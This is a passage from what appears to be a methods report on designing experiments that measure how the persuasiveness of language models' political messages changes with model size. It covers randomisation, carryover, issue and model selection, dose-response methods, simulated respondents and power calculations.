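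Participants' earlier answers can also guide random assignment. In *block randomisation*, researchers group similar participants and randomise within each group. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Block randomization* notes that the outcome measured beforehand is often the best variable for forming the groups. Blocking adds little to regression adjustment when there are thousands of participants, but it may help when only a few hundred read a given model's output.

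### More answers from each person

Asking several questions about a policy and averaging the answers reduces the noise in each person's score. If *k* questions correlate at *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times that of one question. At an assumed correlation of 0.7, three questions leave 80 percent of the variance and ten leave 73 percent, so most of the reduction comes from the first few questions. The 30-point spread in the single-message experiment already reflects this reduction, since participants answered four questions.

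Asking several questions helps more when researchers also ask them before the treatment, because a less noisy first score predicts the second one better. Suppose real attitudes change between measurements only through the treatment, and the questions again correlate at 0.7. One question asked twice leaves 51 percent of the original variance after adjustment. Three questions asked twice leave 19 percent, which cuts the number of participants needed by almost two-thirds.

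A participant can also read messages on several issues, as in the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues. If a participant reads one model's messages on *m* issues and the adjusted answers correlate at *r* across issues, that participant provides as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) participants who read about one issue each. With three issues and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.5 participants.

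The main risk is *carryover*, where an earlier message changes the response to a later one. For example, someone who has just read an incoherent message from a small model might pay less attention to the next. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) covers the simplest case, in which everyone receives both of two treatments and half receive them in reverse order. Carryover does not bias the combined estimate if its average is the same in both orders. If the averages differ by δ, the estimate is off by δ/2, however many people take part.

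Testing for carryover doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Liu and Zhang reanalysed, the smallest detectable treatment effect was 0.20 scale points, but the smallest detectable carryover gap was 0.34. Many researchers combine both rounds only if the carryover test is non-significant. For data like those in this experiment, 95 percent confidence intervals from this procedure could contain the true effect as little as 43 percent of the time.

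Liu and Zhang recommend explaining why the gap should be small and reporting how large it would have to be to make the result non-significant. That size is 2(1 − 1.96/|*t*|) times the estimate, where *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error. For *t* = 4, the gap would have to be about as large as the estimate. In the eight papers they examined, the average gap was 0.35 times the estimate. The first round is also a valid experiment by itself, so researchers can always use its results alone.

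Asking about a different issue each time should limit carryover. It also avoids the risk that people who rate the same policy repeatedly will anchor on their first opinion, which McDonald and Hanmer (2023) set out to test in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*. Fatigue seems a smaller concern. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) bases the finding in its title on five surveys with 15,159 participants.

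### More messages and more issues

Language models write new messages at almost no cost, so researchers can give every reader a different one. In the single-message experiment, each of the largest models had about 2,400 readers and 30 messages. People and messages together contributed a variance of 0.77 to each of these models' estimated effects. Giving each reader a different message would have reduced that variance to 0.38, the same reduction as doubling both readers and messages. For a small model with 350 readers, the variance would have fallen by only about 12 percent, because most of it came from people.

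If only one person reads each message, researchers cannot separate variation between messages from variation between people, so some messages should have at least two readers. Researchers also cannot check thousands of messages by hand, though automated scoring with a hand-checked sample would catch most failures. Experiments that use conversations don't require choosing how many people read each message, because every participant has a new conversation.

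Using more issues would make the slope estimate more precise, because the choice of issues caused most of its uncertainty in the single-message experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues used ten issues in their first round of conversations and 697 in later rounds. They collected 611 topics from the polling company YouGov and used GPT-4o to remove those unsuitable for a British political study, which left 384. They also used GPT-4o to write 360 policy positions across 15 policy areas, half liberal-leaning and half conservative-leaning. They then reviewed the combined list by hand and removed unclear or inappropriate entries.

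A study that covers many issues provides very little information about any one of them. The second study had 27,605 participants, or about 40 per issue. It is also harder to ensure that opinion on every issue leaves room for change. Measuring attitudes beforehand helps with this design too, because it removes most of the noise from differences in the policies' initial popularity.

### Where to place the models

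The psychologist Gary McClelland showed in 1997 how much power experimenters lose by spreading observations evenly out of habit. If the relationship is a straight line, the best design puts half the models at each end of the logarithmic size axis. But a design with only two sizes can't be used to detect a bend, because a straight line fits any two points. The best design for detecting a quadratic bend puts half the models in the middle and a quarter at each end.

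The table compares several placements with the best one for each purpose. An efficiency of 50 percent means the study needs twice as many models to reach the same precision. The calculations assume equally precise estimates for all models and the same overall range.

| Placement on the logarithmic axis | Efficiency for the slope | Efficiency for a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 100% | 0% |
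| A third at each end and in the middle | 67% | 89% |
| A quarter at each end, half in the middle | 50% | 100% |
| Evenly spread | 33% | 36% |
| The 24 models in the single-message experiment | 25% | 42% |

Placing a third of the models at each of the three points is a good compromise. It needs half as many models as even spacing to estimate the slope and about 40 percent as many to detect a bend. However, it relies on the smallest models, and a change from incoherent to coherent text among them could look like a bend. A researcher interested in competent persuaders should start the range above that change, even though a shorter range makes the slope estimate less precise.

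### Designs for telling rival curves apart

In 1975 the statisticians Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed choosing observations specifically to distinguish between two curves. The researcher assumes that one curve, *f*, is true and lets the rival, *g*, fit it as closely as possible. The best design makes the remaining gap as large as it can be:

maximise, over designs, the minimum over θ of Σ wᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ, θ))²

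Here xᵢ is a position on the size axis, wᵢ is the share of models placed there, and θ stands for the rival's adjustable parameters.

Suppose persuasion rises steadily up to 100 billion parameters and then levels off, and researchers want to distinguish this pattern from a straight line. For 24 models between 70 million and 300 billion parameters, the best design has about two at the smallest size, twelve at 100 billion and ten at the largest. With 800 readers and 30 messages per model, this design would detect the breakpoint about half the time if the researchers specified its location in advance. The actual experiment's selection of models would detect it only 23 percent of the time. But a design this specialised is poor at detecting a bend anywhere else, so researchers who are unsure of the location need models at more sizes.

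Drug trials face a similar problem, because they test only a few doses and several curves could describe the response. In 2005 the statisticians Frank Bretz, José Pinheiro and Michael Branson introduced *MCP-Mod* ("multiple comparison procedure and modelling") for these trials. Researchers list candidate curves in advance, with a guess at each one's parameters. For each candidate, they then add up the average responses at each dose, using weights that match the curve's shape. If the largest standardised sum passes a threshold adjusted for the number of candidates, the trial has found a dose response. The researchers then fit the curves that passed and use one of them, or an average, to estimate the dose that produces the effect they want.

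Two of the usual candidates, which pharmacologists call the *Emax* and *sigmoid Emax* models, have the same shapes as the saturating-growth and log-logistic curves that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted. The pharmacologists' versions add a baseline for the response without the drug. A similar baseline would have stopped the saturating curve in the single-message analysis from starting at an attitude of zero.

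MCP-Mod is better at detecting a trend than at identifying its shape. For the five model sizes in the invented table of shapes, the weights for the log-linear curve correlate at 0.97 with those for the power law, 0.96 with those for the S-shaped curve and 0.88 with those for the breakpoint. A test designed for the wrong curve therefore has most of the power to detect an increase. But several candidate curves will usually pass the test together, and choosing between them requires many more models, as detecting curvature does.

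A more basic problem with the comparison to drugs is that pharmacologists can choose any dose, and 20 milligrams contains the same drug as 10. Models come only in the sizes that developers release, and a larger model may also have different training data or post-training. None of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tuned uniformly for conversation had between 72 and 405 billion parameters. Adding readers can't separate the effect of a model's size from its other peculiarities, so a persuasion study needs several models at each size, preferably from different families.

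### Adaptive allocation and pooling

In an *adaptive* experiment, researchers use early results to decide how to assign later participants. Doing so would make a slope estimate only slightly more precise, because the best allocation depends mainly on model sizes and noise levels, which researchers know roughly in advance. With issues treated as fixed, giving every model in the single-message experiment the same number of readers would have reduced the slope's standard error only from 0.16 to 0.15 points per natural-log unit.

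Adaptive designs could help more when the breakpoint is unknown. A first wave could test models across the whole range, and a second could add models near the apparent bend. The final test has to account for using the first wave's results to choose the added models, and each wave needs its own control group in case public opinion shifts between them. Algorithms that assign more participants to the most persuasive models are a poor fit, since a scaling study also needs precise estimates for less persuasive ones.

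Pooling studies adds models and issues without new participants, but each study usually needs its own baseline. If one team tests the smaller half of an evenly spaced set of models and another tests the larger half, fitting separate baselines doubles the slope's standard error compared with a single study of all the models.

Including some of the same models in both studies recovers part of the loss, because their results show how far apart the baselines are. In the conversation experiments, the second and third studies both included GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Shared models must have the same version and prompt in both studies, or this comparison introduces error. Teams could also share a core set of issues and choose the rest separately, so that the combined study covers more issues.

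### Simulated respondents

Some researchers ask language models to answer surveys as if they were people. Simulated answers are cheap, but collecting more of them removes only random error. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) proves under stated assumptions that the prediction error settles at the natural variance of human answers plus the square of the model's bias. The proof supports using simulations only where that bias is small, and researchers have to check that against human data.

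In a scaling study, the most harmful bias is one that changes with model size. For example, a simulated reader might overrate the polished writing of larger models. If this bias grew by half a point with every tenfold increase in size, the estimated slope would be half a point too steep, even with a million simulated readers.

The conversation experiments also test whether a language model can predict persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict attitude change, then used it to pick the most promising of several candidate replies. Its choices made two open-weight Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive. The predictions were less useful for commercial models, which matter most to forecasts. Their average gain was 0.63 points, and the second study found no gain (−0.08 points, *p* = 0.86). The researchers suggest that commercial models'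 replies may vary too little for selection to help much.

It is safer to use simulated answers to adjust human answers than to add them to the sample. Researchers simulate each participant's answer, estimate the simulations' bias by comparing them with the real answers, and correct for it. This multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the simulated answers and the part of the human answers that participants' earlier attitudes don't explain. If ρ is 0.2, the variance falls by 4 percent.

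### Simulating the experiment in advance

Formulas become unreliable when a study combines several sources of variation, a search for a breakpoint and a small number of models. Researchers can instead simulate the whole experiment on a computer:

1. Choose candidate curves, such as a flat line, a log-linear curve, a curve that levels off and a breakpoint. For each, write down the correct conclusion.
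2. Draw the issue effects. The Hackenburg and colleagues estimates give standard deviations of 2.32 points for the average effect and 0.87 for the slope, with a correlation of 0.35.
3. Draw an effect for each model (standard deviation 0.98) and each message (3.42), and add them to the curve.
4. Draw participants with the planned random assignment, including the control group. Give them attitudes before and after the message, keep the answers between 0 and 100, and remove a realistic share as dropouts.
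5. Fit the preregistered analysis exactly as planned, including any breakpoint search and small-sample correction.
6. Record whether the analysis reaches the correct conclusion, a wrong one or none.
7. Repeat at least 1,000 times for each curve and count the correct decisions. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80 percent has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.
8. Run everything again with the variance components at the ends of their confidence intervals.

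Simulating data from the flat line gives the false positive rate for detecting a trend, and simulating from the log-linear curve gives the rate for detecting a bend. Repeating the simulation with different variance components is especially important for models, because the single-message experiment measured their variation imprecisely.

### Two designs with the same participants

A simpler calculation compares two designs to show which changes matter most. Both use the same 24 models as the single-message experiment, with 800 readers per model, or 19,200 in all. The basic design measures attitudes only after people read the message, and uses 30 messages per model and ten issues. The revised design also measures attitudes beforehand, gives every reader a new message, and covers 100 issues.

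The approximate variance of the slope per natural-log unit is

(σ²/n + τ²/m + ω²)/S + υ²/J

The inputs are:

- σ = 30 points between people
- n = 800 readers per model
- τ = 3.42 points between messages, with m messages per model
- ω = 0.98 points between models
- S = 105, the spread of the models on the natural-log axis
- υ = 0.87 for the slope's variation across J issues

The calculation for the revised design assumes a correlation of 0.8 between attitudes before and after, which reduces σ to 18. It also assumes that asking twice shrinks every effect by 20 percent. This lowers power as much as raising σ to 18/0.8, or 22.5, would with the effects unchanged.

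The table starts from the basic design and changes one feature at a time, then combines the changes. The "bend" is a parabola that has the published average slope and becomes flat at the largest model. It varies between issues by the same proportion as the slope.

| Design | Standard error of slope, per tenfold increase | Power for a slope of 1 point | Power for the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.73 | 28% | 63% |
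| Attitudes measured beforehand | 0.71 | 29% | 70% |
| New message for every reader | 0.71 | 29% | 69% |
| 100 issues | 0.41 | 69% | 74% |
| Revised (all three changes) | 0.35 | 82% | 90% |
| Revised, with eight models at each end and eight in the middle | 0.27 | 96% | over 99% |

The revised design halves the standard error of the slope, while adding any number of participants to the basic design would barely reduce it. The last row is hypothetical because developers haven't released eight comparable models at each of those sizes.

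Measuring attitudes beforehand seems to help very little in estimating the slope, but it is valuable for comparing two models on the same issues. If the models' true effects differ by 2.9 points, the basic design detects the difference 38 percent of the time. Measuring attitudes beforehand raises that to 53 percent, and also giving every reader a new message raises it to 72 percent.

Weaker bends remain hard to detect. If the curve still has half its average slope at the largest model, power rises only from 25 percent in the basic design to 37 percent in the revised one.
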